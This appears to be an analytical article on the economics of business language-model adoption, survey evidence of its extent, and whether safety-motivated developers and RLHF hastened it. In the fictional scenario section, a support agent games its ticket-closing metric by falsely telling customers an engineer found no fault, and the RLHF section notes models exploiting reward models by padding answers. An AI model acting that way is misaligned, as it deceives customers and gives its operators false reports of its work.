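# Economic incentives for using language models in routine business work, and whether demand alone would drive their use

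## What is being deployed, where, and by whom

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can write, summarise, answer questions and operate other software. Most companies first encountered one when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many firms have since moved from trials (pilots) to regular use (deployment). Some of that use is in routine business functions, the recurring work that keeps a firm running, such as answering customers, sending and paying invoices, keeping records and buying supplies. The back office is the part of this work that customers never see, such as accounts, payroll and compliance.

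Firms use language models mostly for ordinary commercial reasons. They want to spend less on labour, respond faster, keep up with rivals and please investors, and software companies want something new to sell them. Several leading developers have founders or leaders who say they worry that advanced AI could do enormous harm. People disagree about whether those developers caused the technology's commercial spread or joined one that business demand would have produced anyway. Any answer has to start from how much deployment there is, what it consists of and who supplies it.

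### How a firm puts a model to work

In the simplest arrangement, a worker opens an assistant such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, types a request and reads the answer. An accounts clerk might ask for a polite reminder about an overdue bill, fix a sentence and send the reminder. The clerk decides when to use the model and sees every answer, so they can catch mistakes before they do any harm.

A software company can also build a model into a product that a firm already buys. A clerk might press a "draft reply" button in the invoicing program, perhaps without knowing whose model writes the text. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a large case of this, a generative AI system that a leading Chinese e-commerce platform embedded in its merchants' business software in 2024. Among firms with annual sales below 5 million yuan, adoption raised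 monthly sales by 51.6% against matched firms that did not adopt, and adopters spent less staff time on each order. The platform supplied ready-to-use, centrally developed models, so merchants could adopt AI without choosing a model developer.

The third arrangement is an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task. When a customer asks for a refund, for example, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks it against the firm's refund policy and then either issues the refund or, if the case falls outside the limits the firm has set, hands the conversation to a member of staff. An interviewee in *AI Adoption Is Already Embedded*, a report from the software review site G2, described a website chat that works this way, with AI answering the common questions and people taking the complex ones. This is a single anecdote from a company whose customers are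 software vendors, but the division of labour is common.

Economists distinguish augmentation, which helps a worker do a task, from automation, which does the task without the worker. The clerk's assistant is an example of augmentation. The refund agent automates the easy cases, so the cases left for staff are harder on average than before.

### Paying by the seat or by the token

Firms usually pay for assistants by the seat, with a fixed monthly fee for each named user regardless of use. Developers who supply models to software companies, or to firms building their own agents, usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They set separate prices per million input and output tokens, and output tokens cost several times more.

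At hypothetical but plausible prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a support reply that requires the model to read 3,000 tokens of policy and order history and write 300 tokens costs 0.9 cents (0.6 for input and 0.3 for output). An agent that takes twenty steps and rereads its accumulated history at each one costs many times that. Token pricing lets a manager compare the model's cost per case with the wage cost, which is harder to do with a seat fee. Some software vendors pay for tokens themselves and charge customers per completed case.

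Firms can also use a model without paying its developer, in two ways. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone can run, and a firm using one pays only for computing. Many other firms use free versions. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that free-to-use software was the most common way of getting AI among firms in manufacturing, retail, hospitality and administrative services. Construction, information and professional firms more often bought theirs.

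### What American firms report

The best count of American firms comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the sample contains about 1.2 million nonfarm employer businesses, split into six panels that each report every twelve weeks for a year. From 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, the Bureau added a long supplement on AI, having first tested the questions in two rounds of interviews with respondents, according to its *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025). About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%, and nobody knows how the businesses that didn't answer differ from those that did.

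Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* and found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. When each firm was weighted by its number of employees, the figure was 32%. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it reached 50% to 60%.

Bonney and colleagues found that American firms using AI applied it most often in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%), rather than in routine administration. Of these firms, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. Sourcing, the survey's nearest category to purchasing, was one of the least common uses, along with production and distribution. The survey supplement covered fifteen functions, including customer service, finance and human resources. Those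 three were outside the leading group, so each was reported by at most 41% of adopters, or roughly 7% of all American firms. Because a bank with a hundred thousand staff counts as one firm, the share of routine work that AI touches could be a good deal larger. But "AI" here also includes older machine learning and voice recognition, so the share for language models alone could be smaller.

Firms mostly use AI in modest ways. Where workers used generative AI, the most common uses were writing or editing (85%), looking things up (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Among adopters, 66% used AI only to augment tasks. *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* (Jarmin, 2026), a Census Bureau slide deck, reports that about one in four adopters had replaced some worker tasks, and that most of those had replaced only a few.

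Few firms report that AI has reduced their employment. In the supplement's results, set out by the economist Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (2026), 2.0% of firms said AI had decreased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 95.7% saw no change. The split two years earlier was almost identical. However, the regressions in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they had spread AI across more functions and spent more on reorganising around it. Use by individual workers had no such link once the regressions allowed for the other two factors. These are correlations, but they are consistent with a distinction between helping individual workers and reorganising their departments. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use its models described few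 layoffs but reduced hiring. A manager who leaves a post unfilled might well tick "no change" in a survey. Anthropic interviewed its own customers, so its sample leans towards firms that found a use for the product.

Adoption has kept rising since the supplement. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put overall use between 17% and 20% from December to early May. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census series by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% the previous November. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated a recent average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees. The series will be harder to extend because, under an executive order, the Bureau has since 19 October 2026 asked firms whether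 they use "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was formerly AI.

With a quarter of firms using them, language models are spreading fast compared with electricity and computers. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, notes that electricity's share of American manufacturing horsepower rose from 9% in 1909 to 53% in 1929, and that the share of employed adults using a computer at work doubled from about 25% to 50% between 1984 and 1997. Firms also seem to predict their own use well. TechInformed, reporting on a working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, says that just over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

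### Why executives report four times as much

Over the same months as the Census supplement, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI. The American figure was 78%, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the same work, and 41% of firms across the four countries used language models to generate text. (Nearly nine in ten of the executives reported no effect on productivity so far.)

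The two results appear to conflict, and much of the public argument over how fast AI is spreading comes from people quoting only one of them. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census survey with the US part of the executive survey and with a third survey of individual workers. The surveys differ first in who answers them. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, and the Census sample reflects that. In the executive survey, only 38% of respondents came from firms that small, while 27% came from firms with 250 or more employees, which make up under 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers.

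Weighting by employment also widens the gap. Applying Willison's rates by firm size to Allen's population shares gives an unweighted average of about 23% and an employment-weighted average of about 34%. The first is the share of firms that use AI, and the second is the share of workers employed at those firms. The American executive figure is also weighted by employment.

Allen thinks these differences in sampling and weighting are probably the biggest part of the explanation, but the supplement's figures make that hard to accept in full. Weighting by employment raises the Census result from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap with the executives' 78%.

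Question wording must explain a good share of the remaining gap. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". When it changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", measured use rose from 10% in September to 17.3%, as Goldschlag shows. The Bureau's examples were machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition, and a manager whose staff draft letters in ChatGPT might not realise that this counted. The Bureau also asked only about the past two weeks. The executives could report "text generation using large language models" by name. Allen adds that Census respondents, used to the narrower question, may still take the new one to mean substantial use, and that 10% to 11% of them answer "do not know". He also notes that senior leaders may feel some pressure to say their firm uses AI.

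Britain has the same split, which suggests that a poorly worded question in one American survey isn't the whole cause. The ONS found that 35% of firms with ten or more staff were using at least one AI technology in June 2026, and 18% were using language models. The executive survey had put British adoption at 71%. Only 10% of the adopters in the ONS survey called their use extensive.

Other published figures cover narrower groups than their headlines imply. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives two examples. The consultancy McKinsey found that nearly nine in ten of its respondents' organisations used AI regularly, but 36% of those respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp, a payments company, found that 55.9% of the American businesses in its transaction data paid for AI in September 2026. In *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), the Federal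 Reserve Bank of St. Louis described this as more than half "of all businesses", although Ramp's customers are not a random sample.

| Source | Who or what it covers | What the percentage counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US employer businesses, winter 2025–26 | Firms | 18% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | The same businesses | Firms, weighted by employment | 32% |
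| Allen | Senior US executives, November 2025 | Firms, weighted by employment | 78% |
| Allen | US workers, November 2025 | People using generative AI for work | 41% |
| ONS | UK businesses with ten or more staff, June 2026 | Firms | 35% |
| Benaich | US businesses in Ramp's data, September 2026 | Firms that paid for AI | 55.9% |

The Census figure is the one to use for the number of firms that have adopted AI. Allen treats the executive figure as a good upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools, which seems right. Neither figure measures how much routine work language models now do.

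### Workers without their firms, and firms without their workers

An employee can use a language model through a free account without telling the firm, which would then truthfully tell the Census Bureau that it has not adopted one. A firm can also install a chat agent on its website or buy forecasting software while its employees work as before. The supplement measured both kinds of use, and found that workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms had put it into a business function. In Britain, the ONS found that 55% of employed people used AI for work or education, well above the figure for firms.

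Individual use is widespread but limited. In Allen's figures, only 12% of American workers used generative AI daily. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that fewer than half of workers had adopted it within most occupations and tasks, so one person may use it while another in nearly the same job does not.

"Business demand" therefore covers two different things: many people picking up a cheap or free tool because it saves them some typing, and managers paying to rebuild a process around a model. A worker can change assistants in minutes, but a firm has more to undo once it has connected an agent to its order database, tested it and trained staff to take over its hard cases.

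### Which developers count as safety-motivated

A safety-motivated developer is a model developer whose founders or leaders gave reducing the risks from AI as a main reason for starting or running the company. The definition uses stated aims because actual motives are not on record. Three large suppliers have some claim to the label, though people dispute each claim.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In a 2011 interview, Legg ranked AI as the leading risk of the century. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, so businesses now buy a Google product, which Google sells for its own reasons. Whether Google DeepMind counts as a developer motivated by concern about AI risk depends on whether the founders' worries still influence its decisions.

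OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and its founders spoke openly of catastrophic risk. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm and took a large investment from Microsoft. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. People disagree about whether OpenAI belongs on the list, with some citing this later record against it and others citing its founding in its favor.

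Of the three companies, Anthropic has the strongest stated commitment to safety. People who had left OpenAI founded it in 2021 and made safety its declared purpose. Critics say it speeds up the race it warns about by selling ever more capable models to the same customers as its competitors. Defenders reply that a developer has to be at the front to study the most capable systems and to influence how others build them. Professed concern does not distinguish Anthropic from the other two, since the heads of all three companies signed a one-sentence public statement in May 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

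Imagining a world without safety-motivated developers depends heavily on which companies the label covers. If it covers only Anthropic, businesses could still buy from OpenAI and Google. If it covers all three, they would have to buy from Meta, Mistral, the Chinese laboratories and whichever companies had grown up in their place.

### Three questions that sound like one

A claim about what would have happened without a particular person, company or event is a counterfactual. People who argue over whether safety-motivated developers "caused" businesses to use language models are often answering different counterfactual questions.

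If such a developer left the market today, deployment would continue to the extent that the developer is replaceable, meaning that others would do the same thing in its place. That depends on which rival models are on sale now and how hard it is to switch to them. It can be tested when a supplier is cut off, as sometimes happens. But being replaceable today is little evidence that the developer was replaceable in the past, because once a product exists and competitors know how to build it, they can continue without whoever made it first.

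No event can test whether language models would have been deployed without safety-motivated developers, or when. The useful answer is an estimate of how long deployment would have been delayed. If other companies would have reached the same point two years later, the safety-motivated developers are responsible for two years of earlier use and whatever followed from the head start. Those who think the delay would have been close to zero regard deployment as overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes, each sufficient on its own, so removing one changes little.

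If demand alone had driven adoption, businesses might have adopted language models on much the same schedule but ended up with different products, such as narrow tools inside existing software instead of general assistants, or models that follow instructions less reliably and refuse fewer requests. Demand could therefore have made deployment inevitable while safety-motivated developers shaped what firms deployed.

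## The view that demand from businesses is enough

The simplest account of why language models are spreading through offices is that they do cheaply what firms already pay people to do. Nearly every firm employs people to answer customers, chase invoices and update records, and this work consists mostly of reading and writing text. If a program can do part of it for less than it costs in wages, some firms will buy the program. Their spending will attract companies that can build such programs, and competition between those companies will lower the price and bring in more buyers. On this account, it hardly matters who builds the models, because if one supplier were missing, another would take its place.

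A language model doesn't have to do a whole job for businesses to buy it. If it can handle 30 of every 100 customer messages, a firm will pay for those 30 and keep its staff for the rest. A supplier also doesn't need most firms as customers, because a few banks and retailers with thousands of clerks each could support it.

### What firms would be paying for

Wages are the obvious saving, but a manager who can't cut the payroll may still want to shorten a backlog. In the simplest model of a queue, with one clerk and random arrivals and case lengths, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average length of a case, where ρ is the share of the time that the clerk is busy. A clerk who needs six minutes per case and is busy 90% of the time keeps customers waiting 54 minutes on average. If a model takes one case in nine, the clerk is busy 80% of the time and the wait falls to 24 minutes. (The gain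 is smaller if the model takes only the easy cases, because the remaining ones take longer.)

Round-the-clock service is also expensive because a week has 168 hours, so keeping one position staffed takes 4.2 people on forty-hour weeks, before allowing for illness and holidays. A firm must pay whoever works at four in the morning, even if they have little to do, but it pays almost nothing for an idle model billed by the token.

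Staff turnover adds recruiting and training costs, and it also makes people easier to replace with software. If 30% of a support department leaves each year, a manager who hires no replacements would have about half the staff left after two years (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) without dismissing anyone. That fits the reduced hiring that Anthropic's business customers described.

Language models could help a firm get lower prices from its suppliers. Buyers negotiate the largest contracts and let many of the others renew on the supplier's terms, because a day spent negotiating a $5,000 order would cost more than it saved. If a model can handle the correspondence for a few dollars, it becomes worthwhile to ask for a 2% discount on that order, which would save $100.

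Sales figures suggest that demand is strong. *Two Anthropics*, Dubach's commentary for investors, reports that Anthropic's revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and an annual rate of about $10 billion by the end of 2025. Software companies' growth normally slows as they get larger. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites data from the investor ICONIQ showing that fast-growing software companies' growth rates fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. By that rule, a company that had just grown tenfold to $1 billion would have grown by roughly 90% to 230% the following year. Anthropic grew by around 800% in 2025, and OpenAI, which was already larger, grew by 200% to 300%.

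These sales include consumer subscriptions and programming tools as well as office work. They also measure demand for products that two companies had already built, so they can't show what firms would have bought, or when, if neither company had existed.

### A back office that nobody worried about

A thought experiment from the online debate over AI risk takes the demand view to its extreme. In it, the writers who first publicised the dangers of advanced AI never reached the future founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so those laboratories don't exist. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories do most of the research, and nobody talks about building a general intelligence. Neural networks still become widely used after a breakthrough in image recognition, but companies buy the chips and refit their data centres years later than they really did. The transformer, the design behind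 today's language models, still comes out of work on machine translation.

In 2021 the cloud companies, which rent out computing, quietly add large language models to their price lists as if they were a new kind of storage. The models are crude, between OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 and its GPT-3 of 2020 in ability. Vendors sell tokens and leave customers to deal with offensive or wrong output. They see little reason to pay for training on people's ratings of answers, a step whose commercial importance is disputed. Even so, purchasing officers find during the pandemic that a model trained on a thousand-page vendor manual can negotiate better unit prices than the median human.

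Two markets have formed by 2023. Large firms buy from the cloud companies, which compete on speed, reliability and where they store the data. Researchers at the same companies also publish smaller open-weight models to win over programmers, and medium-sized firms threaten to switch to these when they negotiate their cloud bills. The public notices the change in the spring of 2025. By then, help-desk queues have shrunk, language models write procurement emails, and three logistics firms have each replaced the night shift with one engineer and an emergency phone.

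The failures are mundane. For example, a telecom company measures its support agent by how many tickets it closes, and the agent learns to close them by falsely telling customers that an engineer has visited and found no fault. The company apologises, vendors sell dashboards for monitoring agents, and firms keep using them because the savings outweigh the embarrassment.

Heavy investment begins only when the big companies notice that models reliably improve as they get larger. By then computing is much cheaper. A model as big as GPT-4 costs several million dollars in 2026, whereas the real GPT-4 cost a hundred million or more in 2023. The companies can therefore afford to build several generations quickly. By 2028 they have roughly caught up with the faster forecasts made in the real world, but they have done far less work on safety.

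The story is fiction and comes with an admission that none of it is evidence. It is meant to cast doubt on an equally made-up rival story, in which a world without safety-motivated developers would have had more time to prepare.

Even so, its dates count against the view that those developers made no difference. The imagined companies reach the computing scale of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in 2025 and the size of GPT-4 in 2026, each about three years later than the real model.

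The scenario also greatly overstates what weak models can do for a business. In it, offices hand over their help desks to models no better than those of 2022. Real firms have had far better models, and most American firms still don't use AI. A model halfway between GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have had trouble staying on the subject of a purchasing email, let alone beating a professional negotiator. In June 2025 Dwarkesh (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued that large companies had not transformed their work with language models because it was hard to get humanlike labour out of them, not because management was stodgy. Dwarkesh has since come to expect much faster progress, but most buyers arrive only after a product works, so somebody has to fund the years before that.

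The late catch-up is also doubtful. It requires costs to fall from $100 million to, say, $5 million in three years, a factor of twenty. Computing power per dollar has tended to double every two or three years, which gives less than a factor of three. The scenario also includes an extra supply of chips after ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, licenses its technology to others, but that is unrelated to whether anyone worries about AI. Better training methods would have to provide much of the remaining saving, and in the real world many of those methods came from the well-funded race that the scenario removes.

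### Anthropic's founding premise

Anthropic's founders also expected the technology to arrive, but they reasoned more from technical trends than from the market. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains their reasoning. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. In 2019 several of the future founders worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more parameters, data and computing power. Some abilities that had looked like possible barriers in 2019, such as logical reasoning, no longer did. Training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could spend much more. The company thought that most or all knowledge work might be automatable before long. It said it might have preferred slower progress but had to prepare for what it expected.

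This belief doesn't oblige anyone to build the technology. Anthropic's further reason for building it was that safety research needs the largest models. Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to retrain a model and examine its internal workings, which they can't do as paying customers of another developer.

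Anthropic still uses the premise, but conditionally. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, calls the company's position "a calculated bet". "If powerful AI is coming regardless", the company would rather have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines powerful AI as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, with every interface that a person working remotely would have. Processing a refund requires far less. Someone could therefore doubt that companies would have built powerful AI without a few determined laboratories and still think that routine office use was bound to come. The opposite view would be much harder to hold, since a developer working toward powerful AI would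 early on produce a model that could help an invoice clerk.

Dubach judges that the premise of Anthropic's founding case, that powerful AI is coming regardless, "is doing fine", while a second claim, that competing on safety would lead rivals to raise their standards, is under strain. This overrates the premise. Powerful AI may well be arriving, but Anthropic has spent five years helping to build it, so its arrival can't show that it would have come without Anthropic.

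Anthropic is also not a neutral judge, because the premise justifies its business. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 statement, Matuschak objected that the company never discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who would all face strong pressure to go faster. Matuschak also found nothing on how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories. The second objection matters more here, because "regardless" is only true if one developer's actions have little effect on the others.

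Anthropic did recognise part of this problem. In its 2023 statement, it warned that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies. That warning would be pointless if the timing were fixed, and the founders' own history also suggests that it wasn't. According to Anthropic, the team behind the scaling laws went on to lead the training of GPT-3, and one motive for the work was to move towards AI that could read and write, so that researchers could experiment with systems able to engage with human values. People with safety in mind therefore helped make language models look inevitable by 2021. Other researchers had noticed before 2019 that bigger models did better, and one of them might have followed the idea up, but they would have had to persuade someone to spend millions of dollars on it, which is much harder than noticing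 the trend.

### Whether someone else would have done it

The argument from replaceability works well in a settled market. If one of twenty paper mills closes, offices do not run out of paper. The argument works less well where there are few suppliers and each watches what the others do.

Suppose a developer accounts for an amount *x* of deployment, and rivals would supply a share *r* of it if that developer disappeared. The developer's direct effect is (1 − *r*)*x*. Its presence may also lead rivals to release products sooner, raise more money or copy an idea that has sold well. If this adds *s* to deployment, the full effect is (1 − *r*)*x* + *s*. When *x* is 100, *r* is 0.9 and *s* is 30, the direct effect is 10 and the full effect is 40. People who argue from replaceability tend to set *r* close to 1 and leave out *s*, which makes the developer look almost irrelevant.

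There is some reason to think that *s* was large in 2023. In the months after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, hardly anyone except OpenAI and Anthropic had deployed models near that level. One critic of Anthropic guessed that the company's existence had sped up AI progress by three to five months, mainly because competition had hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT and GPT-4. A defender replied that releasing a product earlier doesn't bring progress forward by the same amount. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, the defender argued, its research would have continued, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it appeared. The defender is probably right about research, but routine business use depends mostly on the release date, because a firm can't deploy a model that its developer hasn't released.

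The effect also depends on whether a company leads or follows. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post critical of Anthropic, includes the claim that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. Whatever its leaders promised, a company puts more pressure on its rivals by selling the best model than by selling a slightly weaker one.

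Anthropic's early caution is a small test of whether other companies would replace a developer that held back. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By March 2023 Anthropic had begun deploying Claude, explaining that the gap between its model and the public state of the art had narrowed. Its restraint delayed business use by at most a few months, which suggests that Anthropic alone was replaceable in 2022. But OpenAI, which took its place, can also claim to be motivated by safety, so the episode does not show what would have happened without either company.

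Each AI developer can be replaceable even when the group is not. If OpenAI and Anthropic would each have filled the other's place, removing one changes little, but removing both might change a great deal. Each company can also point to the other as a reason to keep going. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for a public sale of shares, reports that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Its rivals could say the same about Anthropic. When every developer goes ahead because the others will, their shared belief that powerful AI is coming regardless helps bring it about.

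Another strong developer also brings money into the field. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing. Anthropic (2026) filed in October to list on Nasdaq, which would let it raise more. If Anthropic had never existed, other developers would have received some of this investment, but it is hard to believe they would have received all of it. Still, the size of the sums also supports the demand view. Quartz reports that Amodei calls the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap", and that much money would eventually have attracted companies with no interest in safety.

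### Late, or never

The wage bill is good evidence that firms would have deployed language models eventually, but not that they would have done so by now. Firms had spent decades moving call centres abroad and installing phone menus and scripted chatbots, often annoying their customers, so they clearly wanted cheaper routine work. They already wanted it in 1995, so demand alone can't explain why a usable product appeared in 2022 rather than ten years earlier or five years later.

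Solar power shows how long a technology that people want can take to become competitive. Engineers built a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, when demand for electricity was already strong. Interest in solar power rose with the oil shocks of the 1970s and fell when oil became cheap again. Solar panels became competitive with coal and gas only after governments had spent years subsidising buyers while manufacturers brought down the cost. The comparison is imperfect, because a chatbot can be useful to a single office long before it is good enough to transform a company. Still, it shows that demand and technical feasibility don't guarantee that someone will soon sell a product.

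Published estimates of the delay are little more than guesses. One participant in the debate over the quiet scenario thought that a world without the early writers on AI risk would be perhaps six months to a year behind the real one by 2025, with different companies in the lead. The scenario's own dates imply a delay of about three years. A delay that long seems more plausible if all three safety-motivated developers are missing, since two of them opened the market for chatbots and the third trained many of the field's researchers. If only Anthropic is missing, a delay of months is easier to defend.

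Google's record is the best evidence of how a purely commercial route might have gone, and it supports both sides of the argument. Its researchers published the transformer in 2017, and in 2021 the company demonstrated LaMDA, a conversational model. Google had the technology, the computing power and millions of business customers before ChatGPT existed, yet it kept LaMDA from general release until OpenAI had shown that the public wanted a chatbot. A chatbot's mistakes could have damaged Google's reputation, and people might have used it instead of search, where Google sells advertising. Without OpenAI, the delay would have depended largely on how long Google, or a competitor with less to lose, waited to release a chatbot.

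## The view that safety-motivated developers made language models sellable

Google had a conversational model in 2021 and kept it off the market, so a capable model and plenty of clerical work were not enough to produce a product. Some people think what was missing was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Researchers who worried about AI risk did much of the work of applying RLHF to language models, and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT. If nobody could have sold language models to businesses without RLHF, those researchers contributed more to the use of these models in offices than people who credit demand alone acknowledge.

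### Before a model learns to answer

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it is given. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, shows how Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline from a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. The Allen Institute for AI trained the same base model further to make Tülu 3, which names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

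If a shop gives a base model a customer's message that a parcel hasn't arrived, the model may well write another complaint instead of a reply, because complaints on the web are often followed by more complaints. A programmer can get a reply by putting a few sample complaints and good answers before the real message (few-shot prompting). An accounts clerk is unlikely to bother, and even then base models tend to drift off topic and repeat themselves.

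They also make things up. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. GPT-3 added invented information 41% of the time. A shop whose support agent invented refund terms that often could easily lose more in disputes than it saved in wages.

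### How RLHF works

The same OpenAI researchers used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They belonged to the company's alignment team, which worked on making AI systems do what people intend. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps.

First, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which customers had typed into OpenAI's test page. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and the dispute over RLHF is largely about how far a developer could have got with it alone.

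Second, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score, *r*. Training adjusts the scores so that the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, a person should choose A half the time, and if A scores two points more than B, about 88% of the time.

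Third, the language model answered about 31,000 customer prompts with no person involved. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty lowered the score when the model differed greatly from its supervised version. Without a restraint like this, a model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, for example by padding its answers because the raters slightly favoured long ones.

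Developers use a reward model to save money, since it can stand in for human raters many thousands of times. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calls human ratings "costly, slow, and inconsistent". Comparing answers is also easier than writing them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that qualities such as politeness and tone have no single correct example to imitate. Few people could write the ideal reply to an angry customer, but most could say which of two drafts would make the customer angrier. Supervised fine-tuning only shows the model answers to copy, whereas RLHF also teaches it which answers to avoid.

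The results would have interested any company with a language model to sell. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given few-shot prompts. They preferred InstructGPT to a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning about 73% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion and is much more expensive to run. The rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%.

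That last figure isolates what the second and third steps added, and the gain is substantial. But it measures how often people preferred an answer, not by how much, and a firm might still have bought the worse model if it were the only one on sale. The raters also came largely from the group whose preferences were used to train the model, although contractors who had supplied no training data favoured it over GPT-3 at about the same rate.

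### The exchange between Christiano and Habryka

Paul Christiano, one of the main developers of RLHF, began writing about training AI on human evaluations in 2015. He joined OpenAI in 2017, where his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use feedback from real people straight away instead of simulating it. A first attempt with a language model that year didn't look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Christiano left at the start of 2021.

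Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers had needed a basic working method before they could study how it fails and build something better. Responding to the charge that RLHF had also made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems, he wrote that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and other tricks could fix the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway.

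Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the post appeared, was baffled. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and Habryka thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between it and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

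Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant for ordinary users instead of a tool for programmers, it was easy to try, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He also complained that if people credited every notable event in AI with an effect that large, the total would far exceed the actual investment.

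They turned out to be closer on the money than either had thought. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google. He supposed that the total could swing by about half from year to year, and that successful products accounted for half of the swing. That left $50 billion to $125 billion for products to explain, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of it. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. As an increase of 2% to 5% in the total, he was happy to accept the $10 billion. (Another participant thought the total was much too high, and that the big companies together might manage $50 billion. In that case the same $10 billion would be a much larger share.)

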